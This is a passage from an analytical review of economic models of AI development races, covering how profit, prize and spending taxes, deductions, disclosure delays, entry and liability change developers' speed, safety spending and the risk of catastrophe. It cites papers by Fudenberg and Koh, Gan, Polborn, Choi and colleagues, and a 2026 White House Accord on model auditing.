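| Lowest frontier in any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Highest frontier in any equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

If the firms stopped by agreement, neither would gain market share from the last step, so they would weigh only the 0.3 against the hazard.

The upper bound is a hazard of 0.8, where a firm would stop even if it always believed that its rival was about to stop. This belief is too optimistic, because the rival keeps pace and takes back the share that the firm hoped to gain. Each firm can see the other, so a firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will stop too, and neither goes further.

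The lower bound is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own next step, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that the firms never stop together before the upper bound. If both planned to, each would do better by continuing alone for a while after the other stopped. So either both go to the upper bound, or one stops early and the other somewhat later. In this example, both go to the upper bound in the equilibrium they plot. When market share depends much more strongly on having the better technology, the firms stop at different times.

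### Taxing a stream of profit

A 25% flat tax turns a profit of 100 into 75. A step that raises the profit by 0.8% still raises what the firm keeps by 0.8%, and the tax doesn't change the hazard, so the firm stops at the same point as it would without the tax. This holds at any flat rate below 100%.

A smaller market has a different effect from a flat tax. In another example, where progress lowers production costs, the upper bound is 0.59 if demand is 5 and 0.12 if demand is 8. Firms with wide margins gain proportionally less from further cost cuts, so they stop earlier in the larger market.

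The flat tax also stops being neutral if a disaster would cost the firm an untaxed benefit as well as its profit. Suppose the firm earns a profit of 100 a year and gets an untaxed benefit worth 20, which does not grow with its technology. A 1% rise in profit adds 1 to a total of 120, or 0.83%. After a 50% tax, it adds 0.5 to a total of 70, or 0.71%, so the firm stops earlier. The tax would have the opposite effect if the untaxed benefit, such as status, grew faster than profit.

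A progressive tax changes the stopping point even when profit is all the firm cares about. The marginal rate is the rate on the next unit of profit, and the average rate is the tax as a share of the whole profit. The proportional gain after tax equals the gain before tax multiplied by

(1 − marginal rate) / (1 − average rate).

Under the 50% tax on profit above 40, a firm earning 100 faces a marginal rate of 50% and an average rate of 30%, so the multiplier is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The firm behaves as if it were untaxed and the hazard were 1.4 times as high.

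| Profit | Tax | Profit after tax | Multiplier on the gain | Same effect as raising the hazard by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 480 | 520 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The tax restrains a firm most when its profit is just above the threshold. A firm earning 1,000 pays almost half its profit in tax but hardly slows down, because the tax is nearly flat at that level of profit. The Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets would also have a small effect. A firm with $5 trillion in annual profit would face a marginal rate of 20% and an average rate of just under 10%, which gives a multiplier of 0.89.

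Fudenberg and Koh's bounds require regularity conditions that must still hold for profits after tax. The gain minus the hazard has to fall steadily as a firm advances, so that a firm with good reason to stop now would still have good reason to stop a little later. A tax with a threshold can break this condition because the multiplier drops from 1 to 0.5 at the threshold and then climbs again. A firm might then find a small step not worth taking but a much larger one worthwhile. The tax can also break the assumption about the rival's progress. That progress lowers the firm's profit towards the threshold, which reduces the firm's proportional gain. In these cases the multiplier still determines whether a small step is worthwhile, but the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold.

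A tax with the same multiplier at every level of profit satisfies all the conditions. With a multiplier of 0.71, a 1% rise in profit would always raise the after-tax profit by 0.71%. If such a tax took 30% of a profit of 100, it would have to take about 64% of a profit of 1,000. This tax would lower the upper bound in the example from 3.5 to 2.6. If both firms went to the upper bound, the chance of a disaster would fall from 78% to 60%.

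A tax on only one of the two firms can work as well as a tax on both. Suppose each firm's proportional gain is 0.5 whatever its rival does, and each unit of a rival's progress lowers its profit at a rate of 0.25. The hazard again starts at 0.2 and grows at 40%. Without a tax, the frontier reaches 2.3 and the chance of a disaster is 53%. If one firm pays the tax with the constant multiplier, it would stop at 1.45 if its rival did, and the untaxed firm knows this. If both went on past that point, the untaxed firm's profit would rise at a rate of only 0.25, while the hazard is already 0.36. So the untaxed firm stops, the taxed firm follows, and the chance of a disaster falls to 32%. This requires the untaxed firm to see what its rival does at once and trust it to react, which might not be possible between a home firm and a foreign firm.

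A very capable system might remain dangerous even after its developers stop improving it. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, a firm weighs its gain against the growth of the hazard, not its level. A firm that already faces a severe risk has less future profit to protect, so a little extra risk matters less to it. If the hazard is high but has stopped growing, nothing restrains the firm. A progressive tax would not restrain it either, unless the marginal rate reached 100%.

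### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although no such equilibrium exists when they see each other's stops immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example has a proportional gain of 0.5, a loss of 0.25 from the rival's progress, a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The hazard is higher than the gain, so each firm would like to stop if the other did. Each firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit per unit of time if both stop, and 1.18 times if both race until the disaster. Even so, racing is an equilibrium when the average delay in news is longer than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, at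 least one firm stops eventually, but each would rather stop second. They prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

In this example, applying the constant multiplier of 0.71 lengthens the delay the firms can tolerate from 15 to 23 units, while a flat tax leaves it at 15.

Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop. When trust is high enough, stopping first is worth the risk. At levels in between, both firms will stop at the same agreed time if each expects the other to, but neither will stop first.

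Faster news can then make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and the other values are as before. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium races to disaster. In that range, a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has really stopped, so both wait, and news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. Below 0.6 units, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. Fudenberg and Koh chose these values for illustration, so the reversal is more informative than the exact delays.

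Even with instant news, a firm in this example stops first only if it thinks there is at least a 4.7% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The tax with the constant multiplier would lower that threshold to about 3.3%, because continuing to race alone would be worth less.

### The contest for leadership and the shared danger

Gan estimates how much of the speed of a race comes from the prize for leading it. In this model, three labs go through a takeoff period that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. It also spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes the world to each generation of models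 for longer.

A lab's payoff is the product of three things:

chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for the time until the lab arrives × (value of its ordinary business + chance of leading × leadership prize).

In the baseline, each lab's ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. The prize is 3 of the 6 units the whole industry can gain, so the prize share is 0.50. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning. A lab a year ahead of two equally placed rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

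Gan asks how much one more month of delay must lower the total hazard before a lab accepts the month. The hurdle is much higher for a lab in a race than for an industry under a common rule:

- Under a common rule, everyone arrives together and somebody wins the prize anyway. A month of delay costs only the monthly discount of 0.25%, so the hurdle is 0.25%.
- A racing lab that delays alone also loses some of its chance of leading, which costs another 2.5%. Its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three labs would remove. The month therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

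In general, with n labs the racing hurdle is

n × discount rate + (n − 1) × contest sensitivity × prize share.

Contest sensitivity measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and in the baseline it is 7.5% a month. The contest adds 2 × 7.5% × 0.50 = 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. Each lab also bears only part of the danger it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this adds 0.5 points.

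Gan compares the two forces by removing each in turn and working out how the labs would then behave. If the labs go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in the baseline and 25% in a second calibration. The 10% and 8% risks in the table are back-calculated from Gan's published percentages.

| | Research share, 75% case | Catastrophe risk, 75% case | Research share, 25% case | Catastrophe risk, 25% case |
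|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only the remaining 39%, so the average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed. In the 25% case, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger force on average.

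This calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 75% and the full-speed takeoff of 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and then chose the contest sensitivity so that labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The results therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a fast race if the other assumptions were right, but they aren't evidence that the contest drives real labs. No contest sensitivity makes the assumed race an equilibrium if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because labs would then spend more than half of their computing power on research even without a contest. The same is true if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. With a takeoff of nine months, for instance, a lab whose rivals spend half of their computing power on research does better by almost stopping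 or by going as fast as it can.

### Taxing the leadership prize

In Gan's model, a flat tax on everything reduces the value of the prize and of the ordinary businesses by the same proportion, so the prize share and the research share both stay at 0.50.

A two-thirds tax on the leadership prize alone cuts the prize from 3 to 1. The industry then has 1 + 3 = 4 units to gain, so the prize share falls to 0.25. Gan did not have a tax in mind, but one of the paper's sensitivity checks uses exactly this prize share. It gives these results:

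| Tax | Prize share | Research share | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a flat tax on everything | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| Two thirds of the prize | 0.25 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| The whole prize | 0 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Two thirds of the ordinary businesses, nothing from the prize | 0.75 | 95% | 81% |

The fall in research from 50% to 8.4% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 29. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that spends less on research at the start has far more of it later. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would have almost the same effect, with a takeoff of 30 months and a risk of 47%.

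The two-thirds tax takes 2 of the winner's 4 units, and the 8.4% row applies if the labs get none of those 2 units back. If the government divided them equally among the three labs after a safe takeoff, the prize share would fall to 0.17. The hurdle would then be about 3.3%, so the catastrophe risk would be between 33% and 49%.

The last row of the table could describe a winner powerful enough to avoid the tax that everyone else pays. The labs would then race at the model's maximum speed.

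The size of the effect depends on the prize share, which nobody has measured. The assumed race fixes only the product of the prize share and the contest sensitivity, so a small prize that depends strongly on speed and a large prize that depends weakly on it produce the same race. But a given tax on the prize achieves less when the prize is larger compared with everything else a lab has. If the prize share starts at 0.25, a two-thirds tax removes 60% of the contest part of the hurdle, compared with 50% in the baseline. If it starts at 0.75, the tax removes only a third, and the risk stays between 53% and 66%.

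Gan does not report a race with a smaller prize at the lower hazard level. A tax on the whole prize would cut the risk from 25% to about 10%, and any smaller tax would cut it by less.

### The White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models and a team that checks these controls, and to appoint an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

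In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. Gan accepts that the audits could lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the safety gain by going faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With a common rule on research, the same share for safety would leave a risk of 4%.

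If the audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the labs would speed up, and the risk would end at 66%.

Making the accord's four commitments legally binding would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. Voluntary restraint by one lab would also achieve little. If one lab cut its research share to the 0.06% that would be best for all three, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would produce.

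Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from how the model separates safety from speed. If an auditor's findings led a company to postpone a training run, the accord would slow that company, but the model does not allow for this. Gan does identify a difference between audits and taxes, since only a tax on the prize would reduce what a lab gains from speeding up. In the model, a two-thirds tax on the prize would lower the risk slightly more than a fivefold increase in every lab's safety spending would.

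### Pacing behind a safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety line, which represents progress in alignment research or public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no risk while the better of the two technologies is at or behind the line. When it is ahead, the hazard rises or stays the same as the distance grows.

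A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance together, both profits grow at α − β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which the firms stay level with the safety line once both have reached it. A leader moderately far ahead of the line pauses until the line or its rival catches up.

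The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising one:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The table compares these two patterns of behaviour only, and Fudenberg and Koh don't rule out others.

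Racing firms advance faster than pacing firms by 1 − g, so when both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both pace. If the hazard is lower than this, each firm is worth more when both race than when both pace, and either firm can guarantee itself at least that value by racing. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. Slowing down reduces this firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that.

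In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither achieves it by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that waits for its racing rival to catch up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, and in a simple case a progressive tax does too. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A progressive tax with a constant multiplier of 0.71 scales both α and β by that amount, lowering the cutoffs to 0.36 and 0.71. If the hazard ahead of the line is a constant 0.4, the tax makes pacing possible where only racing was an equilibrium before. If the hazard is 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium. A flat tax changes neither α nor β. If the hazard rises with distance, the progressive tax helps less, because slower profit growth gives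 less weight to dangers late in the race, which lowers the effective hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A new model stays internal for a fixed time, and rivals see it, customers pay for it and the risk begins only after its release. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however long this delay is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the delay is, although racing also remains an equilibrium in this version of the model. In between, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. A firm that breaks the pace can build a lead in secret, and the lead is permanent by the time its rival responds.

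With the same values, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.6 units of time. The tax with the constant multiplier would allow pacing at any delay, because the hazard would then be above the upper cutoff.

### Seeing a rival move

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way would be to let an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, work inside each firm and follow its research. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but, as Gan notes, does not require the results to be public. If rivals never learn what the auditors find, the audits would not shorten the time in which a firm can race ahead in secret.

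In the static race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about capabilities usually makes the teams less careful. A team in that race learns only where it stands, whereas a firm in the dynamic races learns whether its rival has slowed down and can then slow down too, or speed up if the rival has cheated.

If a lab published its internal test results, its rivals could check that it had kept to an agreed pace, but they might also learn that they were further behind than they thought. A real disclosure would usually have both effects. Being able to check the lab's pace matters only while the rivals still have time to respond.

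*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan about two countries that agree to pause AI development, suggests that the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could pass the frozen frontier. This is because computing power keeps growing during the pause, even if neither country gains ground on the other. The agreement holds only as long as each country could still respond to a secret advance. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response make it last longer.

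## When the absolute size of the prize matters: spending, entry and the cost of safety

In Armstrong's race, doubling every payoff doesn't change how teams behave, because a team gives up only speed when it takes more care. Real developers also pay for chips, staff and testing, and those bills don't double when the prize does. In a model that includes these costs, even a flat tax can change how much teams spend, how many compete and how careful they are. The direction of these changes depends largely on whether teams can deduct their costs from taxable profit. Most of the tax results below are new calculations.

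### Spending to win

Economists often model a race that money can influence as a Tullock contest. Each team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and losers don't get their money back. A team that spends 10 against two rivals who spend 20 each has a 20% chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is V and each of n teams spends x. If one team spends one unit more, its chance of winning rises by about (n − 1)/(n²x), which is worth V(n − 1)/(n²x). Extra spending pays until that value falls to 1, so in equilibrium each team spends

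V(n − 1)/n².

With a prize of V = 100 and three teams, each team spends about 22, or about 67 in total. If the prize doubles, so does the spending.

A 50% tax on the prize has very different effects depending on what the teams can deduct:

| Three teams, V = 100 | Spending per team | Tax collected | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 22.2 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 50% tax, no deduction | 11.1 | 50 | 5.6 |
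| 50% tax, only the winner can deduct | 15.4 | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| 50% tax, everyone can deduct | 22.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

Without a deduction, the team keeps half of any prize but pays all its bills, so it behaves as if the prize were 50. With a full deduction, the government in effect pays half of every team's bills, including the losers'. An extra unit of spending then costs a team half as much and brings in half as much, so the team spends as much as it would without the tax.

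American rules are closest to the third case, because a developer that loses the race and never makes a profit can't use its deductions. At the American rate of 21%, each team would spend 19.9 instead of 22.2.

The teams earn the same profit whether they can deduct everything or nothing, but the government collects three times as much when they can deduct nothing. The extra revenue comes from money the teams would otherwise have spent on outbidding each other. *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) studies contests of this kind, with taxes on either profits or the spending itself. It finds conditions under which a tax raises revenue without burdening the firms, and conditions under which it doesn't reduce their spending.

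A tax on contest spending can leave the teams' profits unchanged. For example, if the government charges 1 for every unit a team spends, each of the three teams halves its spending to 11.1 and pays 11.1 in tax. Its total outlay is still 22.2, its chance of winning is still a third, and its profit is still 11.1. A tax on computing power would work somewhat like this, but it is different from a tax on profits.

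### What the spending buys

Contest models don't include time, so the formula doesn't show whether a smaller prize delays the result. Gan builds on patent-race models, which include time, such as those of Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980).

In a simple race of this type, three firms each make one payment at the start. Each unit a firm pays adds one percentage point to its annual discovery rate, and firms discount future money at 10% a year. With a prize of 100, each firm pays 20.4 and the average wait for a discovery is 1.6 years. If a 50% tax halves the prize and firms can't deduct their payments, each pays 9.2 and the average wait is 3.6 years. If they can deduct their payments in full, the tax doesn't change the average wait.

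With no tax and five firms instead of three, each firm spends less (14.5), but the discovery comes sooner, after 1.4 years. A larger prize and more firms both speed up the race.

A slower race is safer if researchers outside the race use the extra time to learn how to control the technology. Slowing the race doesn't help much if the firms do all the safety work themselves and pay for it from the same shrinking budget.

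### Safety that costs money

The simplest case is a developer with no rivals. It earns W if its AI is harmless and nothing if there is a disaster. A safety level of s costs ks²/2, where k measures how expensive safety is, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. With a tax at rate t and no deduction, the developer maximises

s·W(1 − t) − ks²/2,

and its best choice is

s = (1 − t)W/k,

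up to a maximum of 1.

With W = 100 and k = 125, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.8 if there is no tax. Raising it to 0.81 would add about 1 to both the expected prize and the cost. After a 50% tax, the same step adds only about 0.5 to the developer's expected after-tax prize but still costs about 1. The developer therefore cuts safety to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. A profit tax can make AI more dangerous even when nobody is racing, because the expected profit is the developer's reason to spend on safety.

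If the developer can deduct its safety costs, and the government refunds half of them even after a disaster, the tax halves both the prize and the cost of safety, so the safety level stays at 0.8.

Deductions can also push safety above its original level if a ruined developer can't use them. Suppose the tax rate is 50% and the developer has a safety level of 0.8, which costs 40. If its AI is harmless, it pays tax on 60 and keeps 30, but if there is a disaster, it loses the full 40. The tax reduces what the developer stands to lose in a disaster by 30%, from 100 to 70, but it reduces the expected cost of a little more safety by 40%, because the developer will probably be able to deduct that cost. The developer therefore chooses full safety. At a rate of 21%, it would choose 0.87.

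This result holds only if the developer can deduct safety costs in full as soon as it succeeds. Tax rules often spread the deduction for equipment over several years. If a spread-out deduction were worth 80% of an immediate one, and the developer got it whether or not it succeeded, a 50% tax would lower the safety level from 0.8 to 0.67.

Many of the costs of safety are lost profits rather than expenses. A company that holds back a model for two months of testing loses two months of sales. It would have paid tax on the profit from those sales, so the government bears its share of the loss without any rule about deductions. The tax is most likely to reduce safety work that a company must fund with its own money and can't deduct quickly.

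### The same cost in a race

In a race, a team that cuts safety gains speed and also saves money. Suppose a safety level of s costs each team in Armstrong's no-information race ks²/2. A cut of ε now saves ksε on top of the usual gain from finishing first more often. The equilibrium safety level becomes

s = [(W − D)/n] / [(W − L)/μ + k],

up to a maximum of 1.

If k is zero, this is the original formula. In the standard example with k = 20, full safety would cost each team 10, a tenth of the prize. The safety level falls from 0.625 to 0.5, and the disaster risk rises from 37.5% to 50%.

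Doubling every payoff now makes the race safer because the cost of safety stays the same. With W = 200 and L = 40, the risk is 44%. This assumes that careful work costs no more on a more valuable system, but testing a larger model probably does cost more, so the real effect is likely to be smaller.

The table compares the flat 50% tax with a 50% tax on profits above 40. It assumes the teams get none of the revenue.

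| Disaster risk | Safety costs nothing | Safety costs money, no deduction | Safety costs money, government refunds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 37.5% | 50% | – |
| 50% tax on all profits | 37.5% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% tax on profits above 40 | 30% | 50% | 42% |

Without a deduction, the flat tax makes the race more dangerous. The progressive tax leaves the risk unchanged in this example, because the narrower payoff gap increases the teams' caution as much as the smaller prize reduces it. If safety were more expensive, the progressive tax would raise the risk too.

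The refund removes this problem in both cases. A government that taxes the prize to slow a race therefore has a good reason to let developers deduct safety costs in full, and to pay them cash if they have no profit to deduct from. But it would have to tell safety work apart from capability work, and companies would have an incentive to label as much of their work as possible as safety. Refunding every cost would avoid that problem, but the government would then also pay half of what developers spend on speed.

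### How many teams enter

A smaller prize may also keep some teams out of the race. Suppose each team has to pay a fixed cost F before it can compete, for example to build its first large data centre. In the Tullock contest, each team's expected profit is V/n², so teams keep entering until that falls to about F. The number of teams is therefore roughly

n = √(V/F), rounded down.

With V = 100 and F = 4, five teams enter. A 50% tax without deductions reduces the number to three, because a fourth team would expect to earn 3.1, less than its fixed cost. If teams could deduct all their costs, including the fixed cost, and got refunds for losses, five would still enter. The number of teams grows with the square root of the prize, so halving the prize removes only about 30% of them, before rounding to whole teams.

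In Armstrong's static race, more teams usually mean more risk. Moving from five teams to three lowers the disaster risk from 75% to 58% when the payoff gap is 0.8, μ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A flat tax that leaves the payoff gap unchanged could still reduce the risk by discouraging entry. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of that effect, since the contest and the static race have different payoffs.

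Having fewer teams does not always reduce risk. If capability matters enough that all the teams are already fully careful, there is no risk to remove. With a gap of 0.8 and no information, this is true of five teams once μ is at least 4. If each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, having fewer teams can slightly increase the risk.

The tax also has to come early. A developer that has built its data centre has already paid F, and it will stay in the race as long as it expects to cover its remaining costs. A tax announced late in the race would mostly keep out newcomers. Whenever the tax comes, the teams it keeps out may not be the most careless ones.

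### A race in which more rivals bring more restraint

Whether more teams mean more danger also depends on whose carelessness causes the disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how much to restrict its own technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger in a Tullock contest, but the least restricted one can cause a catastrophe that ruins every player, whoever is winning.

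In Armstrong's race, a team's cut in safety is less likely to do harm when the team has more rivals. In Polborn's contest, the most reckless player endangers itself however many rivals it has, but it gains less from a little more recklessness when it has many. A contest between two players is therefore the worst case, provided neither values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

In one example, the prize for winning is a tenth the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and a player whose technology is 1% stronger than its rival's has about 35% better odds of winning. The formula then gives a catastrophe risk of 42% with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five.

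If a tax halved the prize and reduced the number of players from five to three, the loss of two players alone would raise the risk here from 32% to 39%. The smaller prize would then lower it to 25%, because the harm from a catastrophe does not shrink with the prize. The tax would still reduce the risk overall, but by less than if all five players had stayed.

Which players pay the tax matters even more in this contest than in Armstrong's. Polborn proves that all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. So if only one of two equally eager players pays the tax, the risk doesn't change.

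These figures describe the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be totally reckless, because one player's restraint doesn't reduce the risk when another player is totally reckless. Polborn expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would do so if they moved one after another. It is less certain that rival laboratories would do so if they couldn't see each other's choices.

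Restraint costs no money in the main version of the model. If recklessness requires investment, Polborn expects the main results to hold, except that high costs would keep the players from becoming totally reckless.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In the models so far, a team can always spend more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

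In their model, a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. According to UChicago News, the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe could affect every firm.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how such a threshold can arise. Each firm decides what share of its resources to put into speed. Its chance of winning is proportional to that share, and if it wins, the risk of disaster equals that share. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the others get nothing. If there is one, every firm loses 100. A 50% tax without refunds halves the prize but not the loss from a disaster.

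| Firms | Risk, prize of 100 | Each firm's expected payoff | Risk, prize of 50 | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 14% | 7 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 18% | −5 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | 21% | −13 |

With five firms and a prize of 100, every firm would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that withdrew alone would expect a payoff of −29, compared with −14 if it stayed in, because the others could still cause a disaster.

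The tax makes the race safer in each row because the prize shrinks while the harm from a disaster stays the same, so firms have less reason to rush. It also lowers the critical market size in this example from 3 firms to 2.5, so three firms would now all prefer not to be in the race. They might welcome a binding agreement to stop. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggests in UChicago News that AI companies ask for regulation because common rules would reduce the pressure on them to sacrifice safety to keep up.

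According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk that AGI then causes a catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises that risk when the number is above it. With few firms, extra money can pay for more safety as well as more speed. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago News that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer, and that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

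If developers fund their research out of profits, a profit tax would shrink their budgets as well as the prize, and in a market with few firms the smaller budgets could make AGI riskier. If they rely on investors instead, the tax would affect their budgets by changing how much those investors are willing to put in.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, besides consolidation, credible commitments and a cautious public AI project can help in some circumstances. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slower, they slow down as well. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful, as a safer rival does in Armstrong's race.

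### Releasing a product too early

A developer can also save time by releasing a system before testing is finished. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system now or after testing it. An unsafe system causes harm once and then comes off the market. The firm is legally liable for part of the harm, and society bears the rest.

A firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the data early users provide, the benefit of using a strong model to build the next one, and the trouble customers have in switching.

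Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs the firm 1,000 in liability, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Testing always finds the problem, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow from the formulas in the paper:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
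|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | 45 | 27 |
| **Firm releases now** | 53 | 40 |

Each entry is the firm's own expected payoff. Releasing now is better whatever the rival does, so both firms release untested systems and get 40 each, although they would get 45 each if both tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

A firm that releases early takes an expected loss in the first period, which is 10 here if it releases alone, but gains a larger share of the later market, worth 18. Both firms always release early if the gain exceeds the loss from releasing alone. If both release early, each takes only half that loss because they share the first-period market and its liability. So if the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each firm will release early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

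Choi and colleagues do not analyse a profit tax, but their formulas show what one would do. If the firm can't deduct its liability, a tax reduces the gain from being first and increases the expected loss from releasing early. In the example, a tax above about 7% makes testing first an equilibrium, and a tax above about 21% makes it the only equilibrium. If the firm can deduct the liability and gets a refund when it has no profits, the tax divides every figure in the table by the same factor, two or four, and both firms still release early.

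The tax has a drawback when testing is less reliable. If the two systems share the same flaws, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by waiting to see what happens to its rival's. Suppose there is a 14% chance that both are unsafe, and tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems. Each firm expects a payoff of 16 if both release now and 12 if neither does. But if only one releases, it expects 6 and the one that waits expects 26, so neither goes first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. A profit tax makes firms still more reluctant to release early, which is a loss if an early release would have been worthwhile. But if the possible harm to society is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when both firms wait, so their reluctance is a benefit.

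A profit tax also changes how much liability a firm should face. Choi and colleagues find that the interests of a firm without competitors match the public's when the firm pays the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits. If a safe system earns the firm 100 and gives consumers 300, the firm gets a quarter of the benefits, so it should pay a quarter of the harm, or 1,000 if the harm is 4,000. After a 50% tax, it keeps only an eighth of the benefits, and the right liability falls to 500. A government that introduced the tax but left the liability at 1,000 would make the firm more cautious than the model recommends.

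With two firms, setting liability at the right level isn't enough, because each firm would still want to be first. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting AI models that anyone can download and giving academic researchers access to computing power and data, so that being first matters less and systems share fewer flaws. They doubt that governments can do enough this way, and see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

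Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a tax set to match the expected harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, doesn't achieve the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose separate rules for experiments and public release. A tax on profits doesn't require the government to know those beliefs, but it charges a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same profit.

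## Evidence from experiments, other contests and the AI market

A tax on the prize makes developers more careful only if people take fewer risks when winning is worth less. Nobody has tested this on AI companies. The closest evidence comes from games in which paid participants act as rival companies, accidents in motor racing, and biologists who compete to publish first.

### A race with many rounds

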